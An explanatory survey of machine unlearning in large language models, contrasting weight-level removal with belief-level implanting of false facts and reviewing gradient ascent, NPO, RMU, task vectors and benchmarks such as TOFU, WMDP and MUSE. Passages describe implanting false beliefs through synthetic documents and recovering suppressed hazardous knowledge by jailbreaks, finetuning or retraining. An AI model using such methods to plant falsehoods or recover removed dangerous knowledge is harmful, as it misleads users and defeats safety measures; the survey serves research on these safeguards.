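# Belief-level and weight-level unlearning in large language models

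## What it means to unlearn a fact, and two ways to aim at it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Finetuning then trains the model further on a smaller body of text, for example to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. The model's answers about enzymes or football results come from the weights, which don't store each fact as a separate entry that someone could find and delete.

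Machine unlearning attempts to undo part of this learning. A developer collects a forget set of examples whose content the model should lose, and usually a retain set of examples whose content it must keep, then trains the model further. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the typical objective as a weighted sum, λ_f·L_f + λ_r·L_r, which the further training tries to minimize. L_f is a removal loss that differs between methods, L_r is the model's error on the retain set, and the two λs set the weight of each goal.

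Weight-level unlearning tries to remove content from the weights so that nobody can recover it from them. Belief-level unlearning trains the model to assert and act on a false account in place of the true one. Both families of methods change the weights through training. Their names refer to the developer's goal, which also determines how to test whether the method worked.

### What people want unlearning for

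The first motive for unlearning came from data protection law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes how machine learning researchers turned this into the technical question of whether a company can remove one person's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, treats deleting the model and retraining it without the person's data as an effective way to honour the right. The cheaper approximate methods, on Shrishak's account, adjust the model without deleting the data. How far a company must go is disputed. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026),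 in *Models in the dark*, cite both the French data protection authority, which holds that a company may in principle reject the request because retraining costs so much, and Juliussen et al., who argue that a person can demand full retraining because no other method carries a proven guarantee.

The published discussion only indirectly addresses whether a company could meet an erasure request by teaching its model something false about the person, but it leans towards no. Shrishak lists "intentional misclassification", where the model's owner deliberately mislabels the person's data, among the approximate methods that do not delete anything. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, count false output about a person as a privacy failure in its own right and point out that accuracy is one of the GDPR's principles. Their leading case is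 Martin Bernklau, a court reporter whom Bing Copilot falsely presented as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. If both views are right, teaching the model a made-up birthday would leave the old data in place and add a new inaccuracy.

Copyright is a second motive for unlearning. Xu and colleagues recount that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged unauthorized use of their articles. The suitable standard here is extractability, meaning whether a user can get the protected passage out of the model.

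Unlearning hazardous knowledge has to meet a harder standard than keeping a model silent under ordinary questioning, because the person asking may be trying to cause harm. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) hopes to address the worry that a model has memorized facts useful for building bioweapons by removing those facts. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal) and a little finetuning can undo the refusals.

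*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge or the trace that training left. Suppression-intended methods are meant to restrict what the model outputs, even though the knowledge may stay encoded. Gradient ascent, which runs the usual training step in reverse on the forget set, is in the removal group. The suppression group includes training a model to answer "I don't know" or to give plausible wrong answers, so belief-level unlearning belongs there too.

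A method meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it, and the same survey collects evidence that gradient ascent does this. Researchers also disagree about when removal is necessary. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require it, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Deeb and Roger want removal for harmful knowledge above all. The choice depends largely on who has access to the model. Good suppression might be enough if users can only type prompts into a company's website. If anyone can download the weights and finetune them, they could recover whatever knowledge the weights still contain.

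Belief-level unlearning is also closely related to knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues treat unlearning as the special case where the new answer is a refusal or an "empty set" response. Xu and colleagues are more cautious, and accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested what remains of the old association.

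### Success as matching a retrained model

The oldest definition of success compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard formal version, which they take from Neel et al. (2021). Write D for the training data, S for the forget set and A for the training procedure. Then A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is a model retrained without the forget set. An unlearning procedure U starts from the original model and tries to arrive at something like A(D∖S) for much less money. Training involves chance, in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples, so both sides of the comparison are probability distributions over possible weights. The procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights,

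Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ.

This means that no outcome is much more likely under one procedure than under the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5 percent. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning.

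This is hard to check for a large language model, because estimating the distributions would take many full retrainings, and unlearning is meant to avoid even one. Comparing a single pair of models is not enough, since Shrishak cites a finding that two models can end up with similar weights after training on data that do not overlap at all. Comparing outputs is not enough either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an oracle model that had never been trained on the unwanted content, and a few steps of finetuning still reversed the unlearning.

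A model can also satisfy this definition perfectly and still answer every question about the forget set correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a dataset of shapes that includes many circles and a few stars. The original model predicts all of them correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three still gets the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the others, but gets the star wrong, because too few other stars remain to learn from. If the developer wanted the model to lose circles and stars altogether, the reference would instead be a model that never trained on any circle or star. In the drawing, that model is assumed to get all of them wrong.

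Triantafillou and colleagues call the narrower goal "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the wider one. Untraining removes the influence of the given examples and aims at A(D∖S). Unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent and aims at A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of that concept or behaviour. The two goals coincide when the forget set already includes all of these examples, but can otherwise differ greatly. If the model has not memorized the examples in the forget set and could predict them just as well without having seen them, untraining requires no change to the model, while unlearning the concept may require a large one.

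Most of the literature uses one word for both untraining and unlearning, and the confusion causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Goel et al. (2024), who tested unlearning algorithms on corrupted training data. Algorithms built for cases where the developer knows every corrupted example failed catastrophically when the developer knew only some of them. Deleting one user's records is an untraining problem, while withholding weapons knowledge is an unlearning problem because no forget set will list every sentence that bears on it. Removing copyrighted material can be either. Triantafillou and colleagues classify a well-known 2023 experiment on the Harry Potter books as removing specified copyrighted text, while Deeb and Roger describe it as unlearning information about the Harry Potter universe. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that, under the wider definition, nobody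 may be able to say in practice what S_full contains, and that very general abilities may have no natural set.

### Success as leaving no information in the weights

Deeb and Roger start from a fact rather than from training data. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948, the true answer, or 1949. In a world where it dated from 1949 and every text in the training data said so, pretraining would have produced slightly different weights. If an unlearning procedure really removes the answer, the weights from the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way after unlearning. They may still differ by chance, as two training runs always do.

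Formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after the original training, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The procedure fully removes the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For a question with two equally likely answers, it ranges from zero to one bit. At zero, even someone with complete access to the weights and unlimited skill could only guess at random. Deeb and Roger describe any information that can still be recovered from the weights as hidden rather than removed.

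The definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the date could not and should not change that. But general knowledge doesn't help in choosing between 1948 and 1949.

If a developer could find every document from which the founding year follows and retrained the model without them, the resulting weights could not depend on the year, and the model would meet both standards. Untraining a single encyclopedia article would not achieve this, since thousands of other pages give the year. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make I(U(θ), Y) zero, but it would also make the model useless. The retain set is there to rule out such solutions.

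Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model either. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test called retraining on T (RTT). They finetune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it also recovers other, independent ones.

### Success as behaving as if a falsehood were true

Belief-level unlearning needs a definition of belief. Researchers who implant false claims in models say that a model believes a claim if it acts consistently with that claim across many contexts. This behavioural definition does not address whether a model has anything like human conviction. Meeting it takes more than changing one answer. Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that the WHO was founded in 1949. The model should give that year when asked directly, but it should also date the organization's fiftieth anniversary to 1999, place the founding correctly among other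 events of 1949 in a timeline, and mark 1948 as a mistake in a pupil's essay. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use the term "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like genuine knowledge. One of the techniques they measure is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on machine-generated documents written as if the false claim were true.

Take a model that passes every such check, and hold it against the other two standards.

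A model trained to answer 1949 instead of 1948 differs by design from one retrained without the fact. A model that had never come across the founding year would have a rough idea of the period and, if it had to choose between the two years, might split its probability about evenly. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) make the general point that refusals, uniform guessing and the suppression of particular answers are all stand-ins for what a retrained model would say, and match it only in special cases. They also prove that if a retrained model would give some set of answers probability ρ, and the unlearned model gives that set at most α, with α below ρ, then the two models' answer distributions are at least ρ − α apart. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of answers. For example,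 if the retrained model would give 1948 a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives it at most 0.01, the distance is at least 0.49, close to the 0.5 that separates an even guess from complete certainty.

The same model fails the information standard if training left the old fact in place, which the behavioural definition allows. Developers often finetune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Ren and colleagues observe that LoRA therefore cannot truly erase what the base model learned. If someone trains the additional weights until the model treats 1949 as the founding year in every context anyone thinks to try, the model passes the behavioural test. Removing those weights restores the original model, which still treats 1948 as the founding year.

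A false answer can reveal the truth. If there are two possible years and a developer always trains the model to give the wrong one, anyone who knows about this policy can ask the model and infer the right year. With fifty possible years, the leak is small because the answer rules out only one of them.

There is also experimental evidence from ordinary finetuning, with no removable add-on. Deeb and Roger took multiple-choice questions, including a set on the years of twentieth-century events, wrote out each wrong option as a plain statement, and trained a model on those statements. Its accuracy on the questions dropped, though less than under the two other methods they tried. After they retrained the model on some of the facts, its accuracy on the others returned close to its original level, so the true years had still been in the weights. This shows that training a model on false answers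 does not by itself delete the true one. But the method was a fairly crude way to instil a falsehood, since the training texts gave several incompatible wrong answers to the same question, and the initial drop in accuracy was modest. A more thorough implant might also damage the original memory, and the experiment leaves that question open.

### Other uses of the word "belief"

Two lines of work put "belief" and "unlearning" together and mean something else by it.

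Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, define a belief as a proposition that the model considers true, whether or not it is. This is close to the behavioural sense, but they use unlearning for the opposite purpose, to remove beliefs that are already false. In their illustration, a model answers that swallows have gills, which it could do even if this appears in no training text. The model has learned that fish have gills and that swallows fly as if swimming, and it combines the two into the idea that swallows are fish.

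The method first looks for the belief behind a wrong answer. It gives the model the question and its wrong answer, with a blank between them introduced by a phrase saying that the fact needed to solve the problem follows. A search procedure fills the blank with text that is both a plausible continuation of the question and likely to lead to that answer. Running the same procedure with the correct answer yields a true belief. Finally, the method applies gradient ascent to the false belief and ordinary training to the true one.

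Niwa and colleagues tested this on three models of about seven billion weights each, using three question-answering datasets. On questions held back from training, accuracy rose by up to 9.6 points for OLMo, 7.1 for Pythia and 8.4 for RedPajama. With a cruder method that directly suppressed wrong answers and reinforced right ones, OLMo answered 92.6 percent of the HotpotQA training questions it had previously missed, but its accuracy on unseen questions fell from 42.9 to 39.6 percent. Correcting the answers did not carry over to new questions, whereas working on the statements behind them apparently did. These statements may not have been the real source of the errors, however, since the model produced them on request, with the answer already in view.

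*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" in a weaker sense. A "model belief" there is an output to which the model assigns high probability, either a likely next word or a likely whole response. Li and colleagues suppress these outputs along with the forget set because of what they call the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from a forgotten sentence moves to its paraphrases. In one test, they asked the model in which language a fictitious author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books. The original model's answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning with a widely used method, its answer was that she mainly writes in English. Triantafillou and colleagues doubt that this is a failure of the method, because it may have untrained the sentence, while Li and colleagues wanted the fact unlearned.

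## How weight-level methods suppress text and disrupt representations

Negative preference optimization, the widely used method that only paraphrased the answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is one of several methods that lower the probability of the text in a forget set. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of such text or subtract a correction directly from the weights. Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024, but researchers still use them. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, present gradient ascent, preference methods and representation methods as different choices of the removal loss L_f.

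### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent needs only a forget set of prompts x and the responses y that the model should stop giving. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to y after x. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, −log π_θ(y|x), which is small when the response is likely. Gradient ascent makes that loss larger on the forget set, which amounts to minimizing

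L_GA(θ) = E_forget[log π_θ(y|x)],

where E_forget is the average over the forget set. At each step the algorithm works out which small change to the weights would make the response more likely, and makes the opposite change. The output is a model of the same size that gives each listed response a lower probability. The hope is that running the training step backwards also takes out what the forward steps put in.

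Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities: p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k). Ordinary training pushes the right token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push fades as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent applies the same push downwards. As p falls from 0.7 to 0.01, the push grows from 0.3 to 0.99, and it stays close to 1 however small p becomes. The method therefore pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped producing. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They prove that, for a simplified classifier, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

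Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, ran gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B to stop it from answering harmful prompts. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful responses had risen to 60 or more, yet the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only whitespace. Its answers to harmless prompts also got worse. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it kept repeating the label "Answer:". Yao and colleagues were willing to accept nonsense in reply to harmful prompts because they wanted a way to stop bad output that used little compute and needed only bad examples. They also argue that giving no answer is better than giving a false one, which conflicts with belief-level unlearning.

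The Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), a benchmark from 2024, made the collapse easier to measure. It contains 20 GPT-4-generated question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers finetune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model cannot have read about them elsewhere, and training a reference model on only the remaining pairs takes little compute. When Zhang and colleagues unlearned 1 percent, gradient ascent came closest to the reference model at its sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. A developer could stop early, but the researchers found no pattern that predicts when to do so.

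Gradient difference, which also dates from 2024, adds a retain set. Its loss is minus the forget loss plus α times the retain loss:

L_GD(θ) = E_forget[log π_θ(y|x)] + α · E_retain[−log π_θ(y|x)].

Each step now lowers the probability of the forget text and raises that of the retain text, with α setting the balance. This balance is hard to maintain because the forget term can fall without limit, while the retain loss cannot fall below zero. With enough training, further reductions in the forget term can outweigh any increase in the retain loss. Li and colleagues, in their paper on model beliefs, cite earlier findings that the forget term tends to dominate the updates.

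Li and colleagues used MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation), a benchmark built on the full text of the Harry Potter books and a large collection of BBC news articles. It evaluates verbatim memorization, factual memorization, privacy, preserved ability, and how well a method handles large forget sets and repeated requests. They report three scores, which measure how closely the model continues a passage in the original words, how well it answers questions about the forgotten material, and how well it answers questions about the retained material. In an extreme case, gradient difference on the books brought both scores for forgotten material to zero and cut the score for retained material from 0.691 to 0.004. In 2026, gradient ascent and gradient difference serve mostly as baselines for newer methods.

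### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push on responses that the model has mostly lost. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, which trains assistants on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred response and treats every example in the forget set as a rejected one. Besides the forget set it needs a frozen copy of the original model, which supplies a reference probability π_ref(y|x). The loss is

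L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E_forget[log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)].

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with each example multiplied by a weight

W = 2·π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so W is 1 and NPO's update is the same as gradient ascent's. Once a response's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, its weight is about 0.02 with β = 1, but about 0.77 with β = 0.1, a common setting. As β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. In the simplified classifier, NPO still moves the model away from its original weights, but the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, far more slowly than under gradient ascent.

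Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared each unlearned model with the reference model in a statistical test and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This criterion is lenient, since a high p-value only means that the test detected no difference. When the models had to forget 5 percent of the data, only variants of NPO passed. At 10 percent, NPO combined with a retain loss was the only method that kept passing while preserving most of the model's general ability. With retuned loss weights, the combination passed even at 50 and 90 percent.

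The retain loss also unexpectedly improved forgetting. The unlearned model resembled the reference model more closely as the loss's weight rose from 0 to 2, then less closely as it rose from 2 to 5. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain set preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. The resulting model answers questions about the forgotten authors fluently but wrongly, much as it would after belief-level unlearning, though in this case nobody chose the wrong answers in advance.

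NPO can still do considerable damage. When Li and colleagues used it to make a model unlearn hazardous biology and hacking, the model's score on MMLU, an exam in 57 academic subjects, fell from 0.58 to 0.44. Even so, the method was current in September 2026, when *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* described it as a stabilized form of gradient ascent.

### Representation misdirection

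Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities out of its loss. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them on to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that, at one middle layer, these numbers become useless whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject. It takes in texts on that subject, harmless texts, a frozen copy of the original model and a random direction u. In the form that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, with the balance written as a factor α, the loss is

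L_RMU(θ) = E_forget‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain‖M_θ(x) − M_0(x)‖².

M_θ(x) stands for the activations of the model in training, M_0(x) for those of the frozen copy, and ‖·‖² for squared distance. The first term moves the activations for every forbidden text towards the same arbitrary point, whose distance from zero depends on c. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. Training changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their original weights, but on forbidden subjects they receive input that contains little information.

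The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). An early version of the paper calls it Contrastive Unlearn Tuning and uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. The researchers computed this direction as the difference between the frozen model's activations on two prompts, "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as bioterrorism. Training shifted the model's activations on hazardous text towards the novice side.

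Researchers built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure the results of unlearning. The current version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. The questions cover precursors to truly dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, so that publishing them doesn't help attackers. The researchers also withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about the same on these as on the public questions.

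The forget set consisted of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, not the benchmark's questions, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. On Zephyr-7B, the early version of the method cut accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent in biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent in cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. The method of Yao and colleagues, which builds on gradient ascent, left biology accuracy at 59.5 percent but lowered MMLU to 45.2 percent. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance at identifying the right answers. An automated search for jailbreak prompts had succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps on the unlearned model it still produced only gibberish. That attack covered just two prompts, though, and none of these tests involved retraining the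 model to see whether the facts would return.

RMU typically fails by removing too much related knowledge. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, since general Wikipedia text does little to separate harmless virology from harmful virology. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, RMU cut the score for retained material to 0.008, nearly as low as gradient difference did. RMU can also garble a model's output. On TOFU, one RMU model answered a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language with "conformity of routine mathematical literature lies in English".

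Researchers have since produced several variants of RMU. One scales the random target to the size of the original activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features of the activations alike, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in them, and proposes a more selective version. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random direction with one that represents truthfulness. The models still unlearned, and they also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Where training sends the forbidden activations evidently affects the model's behaviour elsewhere, so this kind of edit adds something to the model as well as removing something.

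### Subtracting a task vector

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced a method that treats unlearning as a subtraction. The developer copies the model and finetunes the copy on the forget set until it has learned that material to excess. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives the task vector, a record of how far each weight moved. The developer then moves the original weights the opposite way:

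θ_unlearned = θ_original − α · (θ_overfit − θ_original).

If finetuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then α = 1 lowers it to 0.47 and α = 3 lowers it to 0.41. The only training is ordinary finetuning, which doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does, and the developer can try many values of α afterwards with almost no extra compute. But the method has no retain set to protect the rest of the model, so both removing the target text and preserving other abilities depend on the choice of α.

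*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (October 2026) shows what happens when a task vector is subtracted at too large a scale. The study transfers the vector from one image model to another. At a scale of 0.5, accuracy fell by 23.0 points on the targeted task and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on two control tests, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At a scale of 1, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Beyond 1, all three accuracies fell at the same pace, so the subtraction was no longer specific to the target and degraded the model as a whole.

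### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others, because the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: one in the forget set with probability 0.7, a paraphrase of it with probability 0.2, and an unrelated answer with probability 0.1. If training lowers the first to 0.01 and the other two keep their two-to-one ratio, the paraphrase rises to 0.66 and the unrelated answer to 0.33. The model's most likely answer is then a paraphrase of the one it was trained to suppress.

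Gradient ascent also changes the proportions among the other answers. A step of size η lowers the listed answer's logit by η(1 − p₁) and raises every other logit by η·p_j, where p_j is that answer's current probability. Suppose the listed answer has probability 0.7, a paraphrase of it 0.2 and an unrelated answer 0.1. With η = 1, the three logits change by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, so the paraphrase is now 2.2 times as likely as the unrelated answer, up from 2 times. The next step increases this ratio by a larger factor. If many small steps bring the listed answer down to 0.01, the paraphrase ends up with about 0.92 and the unrelated answer with 0.07. NPO multiplies all three logit changes by the same weight W, so in this example the probabilities follow the same path more slowly.

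In a real network, answers share weights, so training against one sentence can also lower the probability of its paraphrases. To measure what happens, Li and colleagues sampled many responses to TOFU questions from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each came in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable responses were the closest in meaning. During training, gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probability of these responses at first. The increase lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent it lasted only until the training wrecked the model.

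Their remedy is to unlearn the likely alternatives too, and they call it bootstrapping because the model's own predictions provide the extra targets. The version for single tokens, BS-T, replaces the one listed token at each position i with a mixture:

t_i = (1 − λ)·e_i + λ·q_i.

Here e_i puts all its weight on the listed token, and q_i spreads its weight over the model's k most likely tokens at that point in training, in proportion to their probabilities. The loss is the average over the forget set of Σ_i Σ_v t_i(v) · log π_θ(v), where v runs over the tokens and π_θ(v) is the probability of v at position i. Training therefore penalizes every token in the mixture at once.

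With λ = 0.5 and k = 2, the first answer in the example has a share of 0.78 in q, and the paraphrase has 0.22. A step of size 1 now changes the paraphrase's logit by 0.2 − 0.5 · 0.22, or about +0.09, while the unrelated answer, outside the top two, still gets +0.1. The paraphrase's logit still rises, but no longer by more than the unrelated answer's. By this formula, it would fall only if λ exceeded the combined probability of the top k tokens, which rarely happens when a model is confident. In the TOFU runs, however, Li and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the listed answers and their likely neighbours fall steadily.

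The version for whole responses, BS-S, samples between one and five likely answers to each forget prompt and adds them to the forget set:

L_BSS = (1 − λ)·L(forget set) + λ·L(sampled answers),

where L can be any unlearning loss, BS-T's included. If the model tends to fall back on "She mainly writes in English", that sentence becomes a target as well. The developer can draw the samples once before training or keep drawing new ones as the model changes. Li and colleagues tested both versions on all three benchmarks, and the table gives a selection of the results. The TOFU score combines forgetting with preserved ability, and higher is better.

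| Method | TOFU, 10% forgotten, 1B model | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU after WMDP unlearning | MUSE news, questions on forgotten articles | MUSE news, questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.644 | 0.555 |
| Retrained model | 0.64 | – | – | 0.317 | 0.560 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.348 | 0.460 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.329 | 0.465 |
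| RMU | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.509 | 0.496 |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.328 | 0.460 |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.325 | 0.477 |

BS-S has the best TOFU score at every model size, but its lead varies. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scores 0.64 to NPO's 0.63 when the forget set is 10 percent of the data, and 0.60 to 0.53 when it is 5 percent. On WMDP, its clearest gain over NPO is in preserving general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 0.54 after unlearning compared with NPO's 0.44. RMU's MMLU score is slightly higher than that of BS-S.

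The results on the Harry Potter books are harder to interpret. BS-T and BS-S both reduced the two scores for forgotten material to zero, which Li and colleagues count as complete forgetting. But a model retrained without the books still scored 0.303 on questions about them, so zero overshoots the standard of matching a retrained model. The score for retained material also dropped from 0.691 to about 0.385. SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, almost matched the retrained model on the same questions, scoring 0.301, and kept 0.601 on retained material. However, it reproduced more of the original wording than the retrained model, scoring 0.220 against 0.145.

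### Why output scores can overstate forgetting

A model can score low on forgotten material because it is broken. After gradient ascent on TOFU, a Llama model answered every kind of question by endlessly repeating the word "always", even when Li and colleagues asked which city the Acropolis is in. It scored perfectly on forgetting because the listed answer had zero probability and shared no words with the model's output. On WMDP, a model that can no longer understand the questions will likewise score about 25 percent, the same as one that lacks only the tested knowledge and guesses. Researchers therefore report such scores alongside a measure of preserved ability.

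A paraphrase can also score low while still revealing the fact. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, NPO lowered the probability of the listed answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still included the fact that she writes in English. For a question about which book by the fictitious Xin Lee Williams resembles "The Town That Drowned", the probability of the listed answer was 0.17 and the overlap 0.36, but the output still contained the correct title, "The Village That Vanished".

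Li and colleagues therefore had a language model rate how natural the answers sounded and how much their meaning differed from the original, and report that BS-T and BS-S beat the other methods on both. The ratings for meaning are hard to interpret because, in the published prompt, a 5 stands for both success and identical meaning, although unlearning aims to change the meaning. The sample answers are also mixed. BS-T produced a fluent but false statement that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in "the Taiwanese dialect", while BS-S produced a long sentence that breaks down into "translation agony-the-force-is-with-hers-win linguistic language".

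### How the model first learned the fact

How a model learned a fact also affects how well these methods work. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) finetuned models on identical sets of invented facts and varied only the wording of the texts. For example, a model might be trained on one phrasing or three of the fact that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. They then applied gradient ascent and task vectors at many strengths, and at each strength measured how likely the model was to complete new phrasings of the facts it should forget and the facts it should keep.

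Facts were harder to unlearn when the model had learned them in several phrasings, but easier to unlearn when the facts to be kept had been learned that way. When both kinds of fact had several phrasings, unlearning worked better overall than when both had one. Wu and colleagues had considered in advance that varied phrasing might lead a model to store facts in a more orderly way, which would make an individual fact easier to isolate.

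In a second set of experiments, Wu and colleagues put several facts into one passage, as a biography does. This made it much harder to remove one fact while keeping its neighbours. Removing everything in a passage was easier, and giving each fact its own sentence also helped. A company that expects deletion requests could therefore paraphrase its finetuning data and keep private details in separate texts from the material it wants to keep. The experiments cover only facts learned in finetuning, and Wu and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

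In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a small model (31 million weights) from scratch on artificial statements, giving up realism for control over all of the training data. Each statement linked a subject to a value through one of six relationships. They tried to make the model forget an entire relationship by finetuning it to give the same value for every subject, but found this relatively difficult to do without severely damaging the rest of the model. They also cite Krishnan et al. (2025), who found that facts that occur more often in training are harder to unlearn by gradient ascent, and that unlearning them damages the model.

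### Rephrased, reversed and inferred versions

A user can ask for an unlearned fact in different words from those in the forget set. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, UGBench, and uses it to test 13 unlearning methods on such questions with Phi-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B. Its running example is the question of who Prince Charles's son is. One variant asks which person is Prince Charles's son, and another replaces "Prince Charles" with "Charles Philip Arthur George". A reversed version asks who Prince William's father is, and a one-step inference question asks when Prince Charles's son has his birthday.

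The existing methods consistently failed to extend forgetting to these related questions. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. Unlearned models could still recall paraphrases of the answer, which fits the squeezing effect. They also tended to represent the target fact in their middle layers while processing the question, even when it no longer appeared in the output. The second finding is more serious for methods that aim to remove knowledge, because it suggests that training mainly changed how the last layers use the fact.

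If the goal is only untraining, the method has not failed when the model still answers the reversed question. If the training data separately stated that Prince William's father is Charles, a model retrained without the forget set would also give that answer.

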